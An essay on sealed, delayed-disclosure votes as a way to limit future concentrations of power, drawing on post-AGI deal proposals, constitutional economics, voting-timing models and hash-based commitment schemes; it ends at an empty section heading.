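# Sealed Votes and Delayed Disclosure as Limits on Future Concentrations of Power

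## What sealed votes are and the problem they address

A sealed vote is a vote or pledge that nobody can change once it is cast and nobody can read until a stated condition, the trigger, is met. The trigger may be a date, an event or a sufficient number of matching votes. When it is met, the votes are revealed, either as a total or with the voters' names. Sealed votes could help support a limit on power, meaning a rule, such as a term limit or a promise to share control, that binds whoever might otherwise come to decide for everyone else without effective resistance.

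A limit on a future concentration of power is easiest to agree on before anyone holds that power, but hardest to enforce once someone does. In between, while one person or faction is gaining power, openly supporting the limit can be dangerous.

### Early agreement and late enforcement

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses an example to show why early agreement is attractive. In the example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today and have an even chance of gaining lasting dominance through advanced AI. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1, or the two could agree beforehand to take 5,000 each. If both sides care about the order of magnitude of what they hold (formally, if utility is the logarithm of resources), the gamble is worth ½ log 10,000 + ½ log 1 = log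 100, the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while the agreement gives each side fifty times that amount.

The gain shrinks as the odds move away from even. Once one side has more than about a 92 per cent chance of winning, it prefers the gamble to an equal split, although both sides would still prefer some unequal split to the gamble.

The agreement is hard to keep because, on the same figures, a winner who honours it ends up with 5,000 units and a winner who breaks it ends up with 10,000. This is a commitment problem, where it may be in someone's interest to make a promise but not to keep it. Damage to reputation and one-off sanctions give states some reason to keep agreements today, but Forethought accepts that these threats would not deter a power that could dominate the others by defecting. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter version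 of the argument, objected that stronger parties have often broken their earlier deals.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call a commitment credible when the other side believes that the promiser will uphold it, and they identify two obstacles. The first is the "power shift", in which a penalty that looks heavy now may look trivial once the promiser has gained far more than it could take away. The second is the "type shift", in which the people in charge change, or the same people come to want different things as dominance comes within reach. Even a sincere promise may therefore not be enough. Patell and Guest do not think the task is hopeless, because a rival who doubts that dominance is possible, or expects it to be temporary, may need much less reassurance.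 Both obstacles would also arise inside a company or a political party. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe an extreme case, in which a small group in control of superhuman AI uses it to seize power.

Constitutional history gives some reason to think that early limits can hold. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, argues that constraints on AI companies must be in place before the capability arrives and must be self-enforcing, meaning that the main players still have reasons to comply after striking the bargain. Its model is England after 1688, as the political economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast described it. From then on, major changes to taxes or loan terms required Parliament's consent, and the Crown had reason to respect this because Parliament funded the state and could credibly threaten to remove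 the monarch. The essay contrasts this with Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose tolerant policies rested on his own convictions and did not bind his successors.

Even after people agree to limit power, fear can keep them from enforcing the limit. BusinessLIVE's *NO-CONFIDENCE VOTE* (2017), a South African opinion piece, argued that members of parliament should ideally feel free to vote openly on whether to remove a government, but that those who speak out may put their lives, liberty or property at risk. Milder pressures can also discourage open dissent. Kellogg Insight's *Happy Voters or Happy Outcomes?* quotes the researcher Gradwohl on a faculty member who does not want to be seen voting against the department chair and may not know how the chair is voting. In the United States, Templeton (2021), in *Semi-Secret Ballot could be good for impeachment votes*, observed that legislators ought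 to fear their own voters but also fear their parties, colleagues and donors, so measures with majority support in private can fail in public.

### The proposal and its nearest precursors

The central proposal responds to this sequence by having people who are not yet powerful vote anonymously on a limit that would bind whichever of them later gains power. The votes stay sealed during the years when supporting the limit could bring reprisals. They are unsealed later, when the result might help restrain whoever has gained power.

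No known post or paper sets out this whole scheme, so there is no originator to credit. The scheme combines documented parts, and two blog posts come close to it.

Brad Templeton's *Wanted* (2006) describes a system in which people anonymously register support for a controversial idea. Members of the group can see how many others agree with them but not who they are. Once support passes a threshold, the names become public and the support becomes a binding commitment. Templeton was thinking of controversies of the time, such as some Republicans' private opposition to the Iraq war, rather than limits on someone who might be powerful in ten years.

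Adrian Bowyer (2010) wanted legislators to vote secretly, so that group loyalty and hope of promotion would not push them into supporting measures they thought foolish. Voters still need to know how their representatives voted, so he proposed recording the votes and releasing them the day after the deadline for candidates to enter the next election. This is a sealed vote that opens on a set date, though only the names stay sealed, because the measure passes or fails at once.

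In a comment on Templeton's 2006 post, C. Scott Ananian questioned the whole approach, writing that politicians can already use off-the-record conversation for this purpose. They and their aides sound each other out in private, give assurances they can later deny, and go public when enough of them agree. This is a fair objection for a vote next month. It is weaker for a limit that must hold in ten years, because a deniable assurance is of little use against someone who has since become powerful and wants to deny it.

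### One hundred colleagues

Suppose 100 colleagues start a research institute. They expect one of them to come to dominate the other 99, with control over money, appointments and the institute's rules, but they cannot tell who. On the founding day, they vote on a rule that whoever reaches that position must give it up after eight years. Each colleague casts a sealed yes or no vote, to be opened ten years later.

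If 90 of the 100 colleagues vote yes, the one who later becomes dominant can hardly dismiss the limit as the invention of jealous rivals when the votes are opened, because those 90 backed it when it might have applied to any of them. It is less certain that the dominant colleague was one of the 90. The chance would be 90 in 100 if people's votes were unrelated to their later careers, but someone who already hoped to rise had a reason to vote no, or to vote yes and ignore the limit later.

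A total of 100 would mean that everyone voted yes, which would settle the question but also end the anonymity. A total of 99 would still leave doubt. A design that reveals names along with the total removes the doubt at any number, but it exposes the other 99 colleagues to a person who can now dismiss them.

In 2017 two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, argued for such a limit in advance, though in their own names. They wrote to their co-founder Elon Musk to oppose any structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". *The Enlightened Absolutists* reproduces the email. Founders still negotiating an organisation's structure can write such a letter more safely than an employee can once the structure exists.

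### Secret ballots, delayed laws and public pledges

Three familiar arrangements resemble a sealed vote. They differ from it in what people can read, and when.

| Arrangement | What the colleagues can read on the day | What they can read later | When the limit applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot | The total | The total, never the names | Normally at once |
| Sealed vote | Nothing | The total, with or without names | As the design provides |
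| Delayed law | The text, the result and usually the names | The same | On a fixed future date |
| Public pledge | The promise and who made it | The same | From the moment of the promise, or when its terms are met |

A secret ballot protects the individual voter. The Chartists, who campaigned for a wider franchise in Britain, demanded it in their 1838 petition as a defence against "the corruption of the wealthy and the violence of the powerful", as quoted in SourceWatch's *Secret ballot*. The protection varies in strength. *Secret suffrage*, part of a proposal to restructure European standards for electronic voting, reports that in Ireland any mark that identifies the voter invalidates the paper, while British ballot papers carry unique codes that officials could use to trace a vote. The British state treats that information as secret and, unlike the organisers of a sealed vote, has no plan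 to publish it.

Even a perfectly anonymous vote reveals the total. A commenter on *Wanted* warned that if the public learned that a quarter of Republicans wanted the troops home, extremists might treat every Republican as a probable traitor. Sealing the total as well as the names would remove that risk while the seal held. For legislators, permanent secrecy also has the drawback that Bowyer identified, since constituents cannot judge what they never see. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule notes that Jeremy Bentham favoured the secret ballot in mass elections but open voting elsewhere. A sealed vote that records names is an attempt to provide secrecy at first and openness later.

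Delaying when a law takes effect gives lawmakers less self-interested reason to oppose it. *Far-Future Commitments as a Policy Consensus Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that American politicians pass reforms that take effect only after 100 years, when most of those politicians will be dead and have nothing to lose. Its examples are a new system for electing presidents and a tax on land values. Commenters replied that the interest groups established by year 95 would lobby to repeal the reforms before they took effect.

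The author, who by then preferred a delay of 50 years, answered with a financial penalty. The government would sell bonds that pay out for ever unless the law comes into force on time, so a later government could wipe out a debt by keeping the promise. Somebody then asked what would stop Congress from voting itself an exemption in the 49th year. *Enforcing Far-Future Contracts for Governments*, the follow-up post, also proposes a constitutional amendment that only a unanimous vote could overturn. A commenter on the original post had already doubted that this would work, since an ordinary later amendment could cancel the unanimity rule. Such a delay may well make a limit easier to pass, but it does not protect supporters, whose names are usually public from the first day, and it gives opponents decades to organise against a text they can read.

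Patell and Guest treat a public pledge as a way of "tying hands", because the people who heard it can hold the promiser to account for breaking it. They doubt that the consequences would be severe enough to restrain a dominant power, and they add that American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. A sealed vote is an even weaker restraint while it stays sealed, since nobody can hold a colleague to a promise that nobody has read. But sealing protects junior colleagues who would never have made the pledge publicly.

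### Five choices in every design

Anyone designing a sealed-vote scheme has to decide who votes, what they vote on, how the votes stay sealed, what causes them to be unsealed, and what happens afterward.

The voters should include whoever later gains power. Otherwise the result records only what other people thought that person should do. The 100 colleagues can all vote on the founding day, but newcomers who never voted join each year, and one of them may come to dominate.

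The wording of the limit has to suit circumstances that nobody can foresee. One commenter on the LessWrong post asked which policy of 1923 anyone would have wanted to take effect in 2023. Everyone can tell whether a leader has broken a narrow rule such as "eight years and no more", but the leader can evade it by handing the title to a loyal deputy. A broad promise to share control would cover that evasion but leave much more to argue about. Forethought suggests expiry dates as one way to make the terms of the deals it considers more modest, and its shorter piece adds a procedure for voiding agreements that were clearly misconceived when the parties made them.

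The seal could be as simple as a locked box kept by a trusted friend. Templeton thought no website could earn enough trust for a question like war, so he turned to cryptography. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) sets a strict standard for a cryptographic seal. It assumes a committee of key holders, people or machines that each keep a share of the decryption key. Until the reveal time, an attacker who has taken over fewer than a set number of key holders must be unable to learn anything about a sealed message's contents.

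*Send Message to the Future?* (Li, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2024) describes systems that release information automatically when a preset condition is met, such as a time or a location. A date is a hard trigger to dispute, but it may arrive before anyone has gained power or long after the leader can no longer be removed. For the 100 colleagues, the leader's refusal to step down would be a better-targeted trigger, but somebody has to certify the refusal, and by then that person may owe their job to the leader.

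When the votes are opened, the only result may be that each of the 99 learns how many others wanted the limit. Templeton saw that opponents could pretend to support a proposal, pushing the count past the threshold to expose its real supporters. He therefore made the votes binding, so that a false supporter would help to pass the measure. *The Enlightened Absolutists* suggests that the AI company Anthropic make a binding promise to accept outside reviewers with the authority to halt its work, on condition that OpenAI and Google DeepMind accept the equivalent. At the institute, someone would still have to enforce a binding result against the leader's wishes, whether a court that recognised the vote or 99 colleagues prepared to stop taking orders.

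## Why people may accept limits before they know who will hold power

A group has to adopt a limit on power before anyone can enforce it, and some members will hope to gain power themselves. They might still vote for the limit if they do not yet know who will gain power. Economists who follow James Buchanan, a founder of the economic study of constitutions, use the term "veil of uncertainty" for this condition, in which people choose a rule before they know which position they will hold under it.

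### The argument from uncertainty

Choosing a rule is different from making a decision under it. When the 100 colleagues at the research institute divide up this year's budget, each of them can see who gains. A rule about how long a leader may serve will shape many budgets and careers, and on the founding day nobody can work out how it will affect their own share. In *The Reason of Rules*, Brennan and Buchanan (1985) use this difference to explain why people can agree on rules even when they would fight over outcomes. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, an essay on the book, accepts that uncertainty widens the scope for agreement but leaves open whether it does so enough to produce the unanimous consent that Brennan and Buchanan wanted.

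Uncertainty also makes it harder to rig the rule. A colleague who cannot tell whether she will be the leader has no reason to favour leaders. The philosopher John Rawls ensured this impartiality by imagining people behind a "veil of ignorance", who know nothing that distinguishes them from anyone else. Liberty Fund (2013) explains that Buchanan relied instead on people's ordinary uncertainty about their future circumstances. Real colleagues are in the situation Buchanan described, because they know their own age, talent and ambition. Buchanan claimed only that uncertainty makes agreement "more rather than less likely", in a passage that a reader quoted on Econlib (2010).

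Forethought summarises two classic answers to the question of which rule such people would choose. The economist John Harsanyi (1955) assumed that people maximise expected utility, which means they weigh how good each outcome would be for them by its probability. On this assumption, people who are completely ignorant of their position all prefer the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's utility. Rawls (1971) argued that they would choose the arrangement that makes the worst position anyone could end up in as good as possible.

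According to Liberty Fund, both Rawls and Buchanan held that rules bind people because those people chose them under fair conditions, not because someone had independently found the rules to be right. A sealed vote might therefore carry weight with the dominant colleague once it is opened, if that colleague took part in it under fair conditions.

Vermeule (2001) examines "veil rules", which are rules inside a constitution that keep decision-makers from knowing whom their decisions will benefit. He describes a case in which a decision will mainly affect the decision-maker's descendants. If its effects last long enough, she cannot predict what those descendants will be like, so she cannot favour them even if she wants to. The designer of a sealed vote can use time in the same way. Colleagues can guess who will be influential next year far better than who will be influential in ten years, so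 a limit that starts later is harder to tailor to particular people.

### The cut-off for a single voter

Some figures show how much uncertainty the argument needs. Suppose that the colleague who comes to dominate the institute gets 100 units of whatever the colleagues care about if there is no limit, and 20 if there is one. Everyone else gets 0 without the limit and 5 with it. A colleague whose probability of becoming dominant is p therefore loses 80 with probability p and gains 5 with probability 1 − p. She supports the limit if

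80p < 5(1 − p), that is, if p < 5/85, or about 5.9 per cent.

If all 100 colleagues have the same chance, p is 1 per cent. The expected loss is then 0.8 and the expected gain is 4.95, so everyone votes yes. A colleague who expects a 10 per cent chance has an expected loss of 8 and an expected gain of only 4.5, so she votes no.

The cut-off is exactly one in 17, and the chances of 100 people cannot add up to more than one. If everybody judges their own chance correctly, at most 16 colleagues can be above the cut-off, and at least 84 have no reason to vote no. Even if the favourites were obvious to everyone, the limit would pass comfortably, though not unanimously.

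Given these figures, both Harsanyi and Rawls would approve of the limit, because it raises the total from 100 to 515 and the worst position from 0 to 5. They would disagree if the limit gave each ordinary colleague only 0.5. Harsanyi's voters would reject it because the total would fall from 100 to 69.5, but Rawls's would still accept it because the worst position would rise from 0 to 0.5.

A larger prize makes people less willing to accept a limit. If dominance without a limit were worth 1,000 units instead of 100, the cut-off would fall to about 0.5 per cent, and colleagues with an equal 1 per cent chance would all vote against the limit, each gambling on a win that would leave the other 99 worse off.

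Most people would not gamble so freely, because the first few units of resources matter more to them than the last few. Forethought gives an example with two people and two equally likely outcomes. In one, the first person has 100 units and the second has 25, and in the other the amounts are reversed. If utility is the square root of resources, each person's expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5. If they agree beforehand to split the total of 125 equally, each has a utility of √62.5, or about 7.9, in either outcome. The agreement therefore raises both people's expected utility without creating any new resources.

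The same method moves the cut-off at the institute. In the table, r is the number of units that a colleague ends up with.

| Utility of r units | Attitude to risk | Loss if dominant | Gain if not | Supports the limit if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | Neutral | 80 | 5 | 5.9% |
| √r | Averse | 5.53 | 2.24 | 28.8% |
| log₁₀(1 + r) | More averse | 0.68 | 0.78 | 53.3% |
| r² | Attracted | 9,600 | 25 | 0.3% |

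A colleague with square-root utility supports the limit even if she expects a 10 per cent chance of dominating, and one with logarithmic utility supports it even if she expects a 50 per cent chance. The colleague in the last row, who values each additional unit of power more than the one before, votes no at an ordinary 1 per cent chance. Risk aversion is therefore an uncertain basis for predicting wide support, because the people most determined to rise may be the least averse to risk.

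### What people already know about their prospects

The calculation assumes that each voter can estimate p, and its result depends heavily on how she does so. A lecturer in public choice, writing on Econlib (2010), doubted that real constitution-makers are uncertain enough for Buchanan's theory to describe them. He allowed that a veil may apply to some constitutional rules but thought that most rules permanently lock in existing advantages. He cited the United States Constitution as evidence and invited readers to go through Magna Carta with him to see which theory better predicted its contents. At the institute, a founder who had brought in most of the money might accept an eight-year limit on directors but propose exempting the chair of the finance committee.

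On the original figures, accurate knowledge of this kind can reduce the vote for the limit by at most 16. Overconfidence could reduce it by much more. If each of the 100 colleagues believed they had a 10 per cent chance of becoming dominant, those chances would add up to ten dominant people, though the institute will have only one. All 100 would then vote against the limit, even though it raises the average colleague's result from 1 to 5.15. Risk aversion provides some protection, since a colleague with square-root utility would vote against the limit only if they believed their chance was above 28.8 per cent.

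If there is an even chance that the dominant colleague will be a newcomer who never voted, each founder's chance of dominating falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which makes it easier to vote yes. If the founders were sure that a newcomer would dominate, they would have nothing to lose, and a unanimous yes vote would be unsurprising. But the easier this makes it to get votes for a limit, the less those votes can prove to the person it restrains.

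### Voting early or waiting

People who agree that a limit may be needed can still disagree about when to vote on it. *When the powerful drag their feet* (Schure, Passarelli and Scoones, 2007) models that disagreement. A group wants to cap an activity that benefits each member but harms the others, such as drawing on a shared resource. Each member has a "type" between 0 and 1, the level of the activity they would choose without a cap. Under a cap r, a member whose type is above r has to cut back to r and gives up some of the benefit, while a member whose type is below r carries on as before. All types between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and at first nobody knows their own.

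The members first vote on whether to set the cap early, before they learn their types, or late, when all the types are public. They then vote on the cap. Some members have more votes than others, and each decision needs a qualified majority.

In an early vote, every member faces the same calculation. If v(r) is the expected benefit to the group from a cap r, and c is the cost of cutting back by a given amount, each member wants to maximise

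v(r) − ∫ᵣ¹ c(δ − r) dδ,

where δ is the type that the member might turn out to have. The integral adds up the costs of cutting back over all the types above the cap. Since nobody knows their type, everyone prefers the same cap, and the vote is unanimous. In a late vote, each member knows what the cap would cost, and those with more votes can steer the result towards their own interests. A member's expected result from a late vote therefore rises with voting power, while an early vote treats everyone alike. Members with a lot of power tend to want to wait, and the others tend to want to decide at once.

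In their model, Schure and colleagues distinguish a member's power, meaning its votes, from its size, meaning how much its behaviour affects the group. Among members with equal votes, the large ones prefer to decide early because, if a large member loses a late vote, the winners gain more from making it cut back and so choose a stricter cap. A powerful member delays the decision only if its power outweighs this risk.

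Stalling is also easy, because the group votes late unless a qualified majority agrees to decide early. Members with enough votes can block an early decision that would be better for the group on average. Schure and colleagues note that the others could prevent this by compensating the powerful members when the group decides on timing. Compensation offered later, during the vote on the cap, would not help.

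Schure and colleagues use oil fields as evidence. When separate owners each drill their own wells in a field, they reduce the total amount of oil that can be recovered. They can avoid this by agreeing to run the field as a single unit. Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins studied such agreements for the years 1948 to 1975. In Wyoming, where regulation encouraged owners to agree at the start of exploration, the agreements covered 50 to 85 per cent of annual oil production. In Oklahoma and Texas, where owners negotiated after exploration had shown who had the best land, they covered 9 to 38 per cent and 0 to 20 per cent respectively. The model would predict this gap, but the three states may differ in more than timing, and Wyoming's regulators were actively pushing for agreement.

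The model fits the institute with one adjustment. Schure et al. assume that members know how many votes they have but not what the cap will cost them, whereas the institute's colleagues are uncertain how much power each of them will have. On the founding day each colleague has one vote, so nobody yet has enough votes to insist on waiting. A colleague who expects to become powerful still has a motive to suggest seeing how things go before adopting any rules, and the others have a motive not to wait.

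Early voting also has a drawback, because the cap is set without knowing the members' actual types. Schure and colleagues point out that an impartial planner would always wait, since she could then set the best cap for those types. Voting early is worthwhile only because the people who would decide later are not impartial.

### When an early majority adds something

A theorem in *Collective Commitment* (Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici, 2016) suggests that even if the group can commit itself early, doing so will often achieve nothing. The paper's leading example is a legislature with three equal-sized groups, A, B and C, considering a moderate reform. If the reform passes, a more radical version may become feasible, and the legislature will then vote on that too. The moderate reform is worth 1 to A, 2 to B and −2 to C. The radical one is worth −2 to A, 3 to B and 1 to C. The status quo is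 worth 0 to everyone.

If the radical version becomes feasible, B and C will vote for it. Suppose the chance of this is one half. The table shows what each plan is worth in advance, using the payoffs from an earlier version of the paper by Roessler and colleagues.

| Plan | A | B | C | Beats, by two groups to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 0 | 0 | 0 | Reform, expanded if feasible |
| Moderate reform and nothing more | 1 | 2 | −2 | No reform |
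| Reform, expanded if feasible | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | Moderate reform and nothing more |

Without a commitment, A and C foresee the second vote and reject the reform. A and B would both accept a promise to stop at the moderate version, which they prefer to no reform. But C can offer B the expandable version, which B and C prefer to the moderate one. A can then propose to C that they return to no reform, which both prefer to the expandable version. Each plan loses to another, a pattern political scientists call a Condorcet cycle.

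The theorem extends this to any finite series of yes-or-no decisions by simple majority. If a commitment beats the outcome that the group would reach without one, that commitment is part of a cycle, so another plan beats it. To prove this, Roessler and colleagues find the last point at which the commitment goes against what the majority would want at that moment. Changing the plan at that point produces a new plan that a majority prefers. They repeat this step, working backwards, until the plan matches what the group would have done without a commitment. Each plan loses to the next, so if the original commitment beats the final plan, the plans form a cycle.

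The result depends on a condition that Roessler and colleagues call power consistency. Roughly, the people who could win a decision when it comes up must also be the people who can win it when the group commits in advance. If each of the 100 colleagues at the institute still has an equal vote in year ten, and everyone now knows who has gained the most power, the limit passes by 99 votes to 1. An early vote would have added nothing, as the theorem implies.

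But the other 99 can no longer outvote a dominant colleague, though they could on the founding day, so the condition fails. Roessler and colleagues discuss this exception under the heading "law of the current strongest", where some people become more powerful over time and a commitment may protect later decisions from them. They also prove that whenever the condition fails, one commitment beats every alternative for some preferences. An early vote can therefore be valuable, but the proof doesn't establish whether it will be in a particular case.

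At the institute, a rival plan could still attract a majority by granting exemptions. Roessler and colleagues give an example in which a trade reform will benefit one of three groups, and nobody knows which. Everyone prefers a lasting reform to none. But two of the groups would rather have a reform that ends if the third turns out to be the winner, and a series of such exceptions leads back to no reform. If the voters consider only plans that treat all three groups alike, the lasting reform wins.

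A limit on "whoever comes to dominate" also treats the colleagues alike, and on the earlier figures it would survive a challenge. If each colleague has a 1 per cent chance of dominating, she gains 0.8 from her own exemption but loses 0.05 for every other colleague who is exempted. Exemptions therefore benefit only the people who receive them, and only if there are 16 or fewer of them, which is far short of a majority. If the chances are unequal, a few colleagues with better chances may bargain harder for special treatment.

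The theorem assumes that people will honour whatever commitment the group adopts, and the colleagues cannot be sure of that. Still, it shows that voting early is valuable to the extent that a majority would be unable to act later.

### Forethought's case for deciding early

Forethought also uses the earlier example of the United States and China to explain why the two sides should not delay their agreement. If the United States has probability p of winning 10,000 units and otherwise ends up with 1, it would accept any guaranteed amount above 10⁴ᵖ, and China would accept any guaranteed amount above 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾. The surplus from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 after both have received these minimum amounts.

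| Chance that the United States wins | Surplus from a deal, in units |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

If the chances are even today and next year's news will make one side or the other a 90 per cent favourite, the surplus that the two sides have to share will fall from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever side is ahead. Forethought shows that, from any starting point, waiting shrinks the surplus on average. If both sides use the same information sensibly, today's estimate of p is the average of what they expect tomorrow's to be. The surplus falls faster the further p moves from one half, so a move towards even odds adds less than an equal move away from them removes.

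The side that is behind wants to settle early, while the favourite has some reason to hold out. Schure and colleagues found a similar conflict and a similar remedy. Because waiting destroys part of the surplus, the weaker side can offer the favourite a larger share now, and both will do better than if they wait. A limit with one fixed text for everybody does not allow such a payment, but the institute's founders could provide one by attaching other terms, such as a generous pension for any leader who steps down on time.

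People with different attitudes to risk can also trade. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie is indifferent to risk and Bob dislikes it, and each will receive either 100 or 10 units with equal probability. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 if the larger amount comes, and she agrees to pay him 8 if the smaller one does. The trade raises Annie's expected result from 55 to 66. It also raises the value of Bob's position to him, from the equivalent of a guaranteed 31.6 units to 35.5. An ambitious colleague and a cautious one could in principle make a similar bargain over the gains from leading the institute.

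Forethought also gives reasons for outsiders to welcome early deals. Two surviving powers allow more comparison and competition than a single ruler who can impose one set of values on everyone. When people are equally ignorant of their prospects, their agreements come closer to what Harsanyi's voters would choose. Once they know who is ahead, the terms depend on who can threaten whom. Forethought admits that the parties would be behind only a partial veil, and that philosophers dispute how much Harsanyi's result proves about total welfare.

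The argument is better at explaining why both sides could want an early deal than at predicting that they will make one, because it only works if they agree on the odds. Two rivals who each believe they have a 95 per cent chance of winning will both refuse an equal split. Forethought considers several ways of enforcing such agreements and is only somewhat hopeful that any would work. It guesses that deals between major powers are the most promising kind and also the hardest to bring about.

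### Foolish terms and how to guard against them

Forethought's main worry about early deals is that people will make them before they are wise enough. It separates two kinds of regret. Someone who insures a house that never burns down may later wish they had saved the premium, but the decision was still sensible. Giving up a claim without understanding what it is worth, however, is a mistake at the time. Forethought compares this to children taking on debt or signing long employment contracts, which the law prevents for similar reasons.

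It also recalls Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people knew little about shares and were struggling with hyperinflation, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little. A small group of insiders ended up with an enormous share of that wealth. An early and formally equal arrangement can therefore concentrate power if only a few participants understand what they are holding.

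Forethought proposes several guardrails:

- Only people who can show that they understand a deal and its stakes may enter it.
- An impartial body can cancel a deal if one side seriously misjudged the terms, given what people could have known at the time.
- Nobody may commit more than a set share of what they will eventually own, perhaps 10 per cent.
- The rules may restrict what people do with the resources they gain, for example by forbidding weapons.

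These proposals concern trades in future resources, and some suit a vote on limits better than others. A test of understanding would exclude some colleagues, so the limit would no longer have everyone's consent. A cap is easier to adapt, because the founders could restrict the limit to a single matter, such as how long a leader may serve, so that a badly chosen rule does less damage.

The option to cancel a mistaken deal is the most useful of these safeguards and the most dangerous. Courts already release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake. Forethought would go further, for example by letting the two sides agree in advance that a future AI model should judge whether the deal was badly conceived. But a leader who wants to stay on after eight years will claim that the founders misunderstood what they were voting for. If that leader appoints the people who hear the claim,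 or chooses the model, he or she can use the safeguard to escape the limit.

An expiry date raises a similar problem, because a limit on power that lasts ten years could expire just as somebody becomes powerful enough to dictate its replacement. Forethought observes that the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. This may have made the treaty possible. But if one side has become stronger by the time of such a review, the new terms will favour it, and both sides may spend the preceding years racing to be the stronger one.

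### Delaying the law instead

Another option is to vote openly on a limit but delay when it takes effect. *Far-Future Commitments as a Policy Consensus Strategy* proposes that politicians pass reforms that start in 100 years. The post argues that a land tax starting that far ahead would have almost no effect on today's house prices, because buyers give so little weight to a distant cost. Current owners would then have little reason to fight it.

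A long delay works differently from a veil of uncertainty. Politicians who know they will be dead by the starting date have nothing to gain or lose. In the institute's calculation, both the 80 and the 5 disappear, and colleagues have no selfish reason to vote either way. A ten-year delay leaves both numbers in place. If colleagues give future gains and losses less weight than present ones, both numbers shrink in the same proportion, and the cut-off stays at 5.9 per cent. A ten-year delay helps because it makes the future leader harder to predict, which brings the favourites' chances closer to everyone else's.

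One commenter on the post objected that the people who oppose a law will oppose it whatever its starting date. This objection is persuasive for a land tax, because landowners already know who they are, but weaker for a limit on a future leader, because nobody yet belongs to the group that would lose by it. Another commenter cited a working example, the British law that sets a 2050 deadline for net zero carbon emissions. Polluting industries have time to adapt before the deadline, which may soften their resistance to the policies that follow. A sealed vote lacks this benefit, because people cannot adapt to a result they have not seen.

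The harder objection is that people in the future should make their own decisions. American constitutional law includes the principle that "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors", which the Yale Law Journal quotes in its summary of a 2002 essay by Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule. Roessler and colleagues explain why each generation is still tempted to bind its successors. If today's voters ignore the preferences of those who come later, they will usually find commitment valuable, because they judge it only by their own preferences.

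Values can also change a great deal in 50 years. A commenter on *Enforcing Far-Future Contracts for Governments* imagined an earlier government binding its successors to prevent same-sex marriage, and predicted that courts would refuse to honour the bargain. The author replied that he would use the method only for policies with a nearly mathematical justification, such as replacing the American system for electing presidents. A critic of the first post had already objected that the mathematics of voting may be certain, but applying it assumes that the world will still fit it. The author also conceded that in 1923 he would not have chosen any policy to take effect a century later.

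This objection is weaker against a limit on power than against most delayed laws. A land tax settles a question for later generations, whereas a rule that leaders must step down after eight years leaves them free to decide most questions. The rule does stop later colleagues from keeping an excellent director for a ninth year, even if they wanted to. The founders could allow a free majority to repeal it, but they would then have to make sure that the majority really was free when one person controlled everybody's salary.

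Colleagues who join later have the least reason to object to a limit when the rule and the result of the vote are both public, because they can read them before accepting the job. If the vote is sealed, a newcomer in year five may know that the founders voted on an eight-year limit, but not whether it passed. If she later dominates the institute, she can fairly say that nobody told her when she joined that the limit had passed.

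## How votes are sealed and kept anonymous

The institute's votes have to stay unreadable until year ten and then open on schedule, even if the most powerful person there wants them opened early or never. A locked drawer would be enough for a week, but over ten years its owner may leave, lose the key or start working for that person, so most designs rely on cryptography.

### Fixing a vote without showing it

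The basic tool is a commitment scheme, which fixes a message without revealing it. A scheme is "binding" if nobody can change the message afterwards and "hiding" if nobody can read it early. Galileo used a crude one. According to a commenter in the LessWrong thread *Is there a convenient way to make “sealed” predictions?*, he published an anagram of a sentence about Saturn and later unscrambled it to prove that he had made the observation first.

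The modern equivalent uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length. Computing a hash takes an instant, but the only known way to recover the text from its hash is to guess texts and hash each one. A colleague could hash the word "yes" and pin the result to a noticeboard. Ten years later, she would show people the word, and they could hash it and compare the result with the one on the noticeboard. She could not switch to "no", because "no" has a different hash and nobody knows how to find two texts with the same hash.

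This commitment is binding, but it does not hide the vote. A director can hash "yes" and "no" and see which result matches the one on the noticeboard.

The remedy is to add a random string to the vote before hashing it:

1. The colleague writes her vote, M, and generates a random string, R, of perhaps 100 characters.
2. She joins the two and computes H = SHA-512(M‖R), where SHA-512 is a standard hash function and ‖ means "followed by".
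3. She publishes H and keeps M and R to herself.
4. To open the vote, she publishes M and R, and anyone can recompute H.

The director must now guess R as well as the vote. Even if R held only 128 random bits, there would be 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible values of R for each answer. Every colleague needs a different R. Otherwise, the first person to open a vote would expose everyone else's.

A commitment proves little if people can make several and discard some. One commenter in the thread pointed out that a forecaster could post ten sealed letters with ten different predictions and burn the nine that turned out wrong. A colleague who deposited both a "yes" and a "no" could likewise later open whichever suited her. The institute therefore has to accept exactly one commitment from each voter and keep them all. For the same reason, George, a pseudonymous developer who built a web app for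 sealed predictions, does not let users delete claims.

### Why voters should not have to open their own votes

Suppose 90 of the 100 colleagues committed to "yes" and 10 to "no". In year ten, the dominant colleague controls everyone's salary, and each voter has to come forward with her random string. If 81 of the yes voters stay silent and all the no voters come forward, the count will be 9 votes for the limit and 10 against it.

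The leader's own vote would be the most useful one to see, but the leader can refuse to open it. Nobody can draw a firm conclusion from that refusal, because a voter who has lost her random string looks the same as one who is hiding it. Counting every unopened vote as a "yes" would remove the leader's reason to hide a "yes" vote, but it would also count voters who lost their strings as "yes" votes, whether or not they voted that way.

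Li and colleagues find the same fault in electronic voting systems that use commitments, because each person who made a commitment must act to reveal it. A vote that stays sealed for a long time needs a way to be opened without the voter. The two main options are to make the key the answer to a very long calculation or to give the key to other people.

### Puzzles that take years to solve

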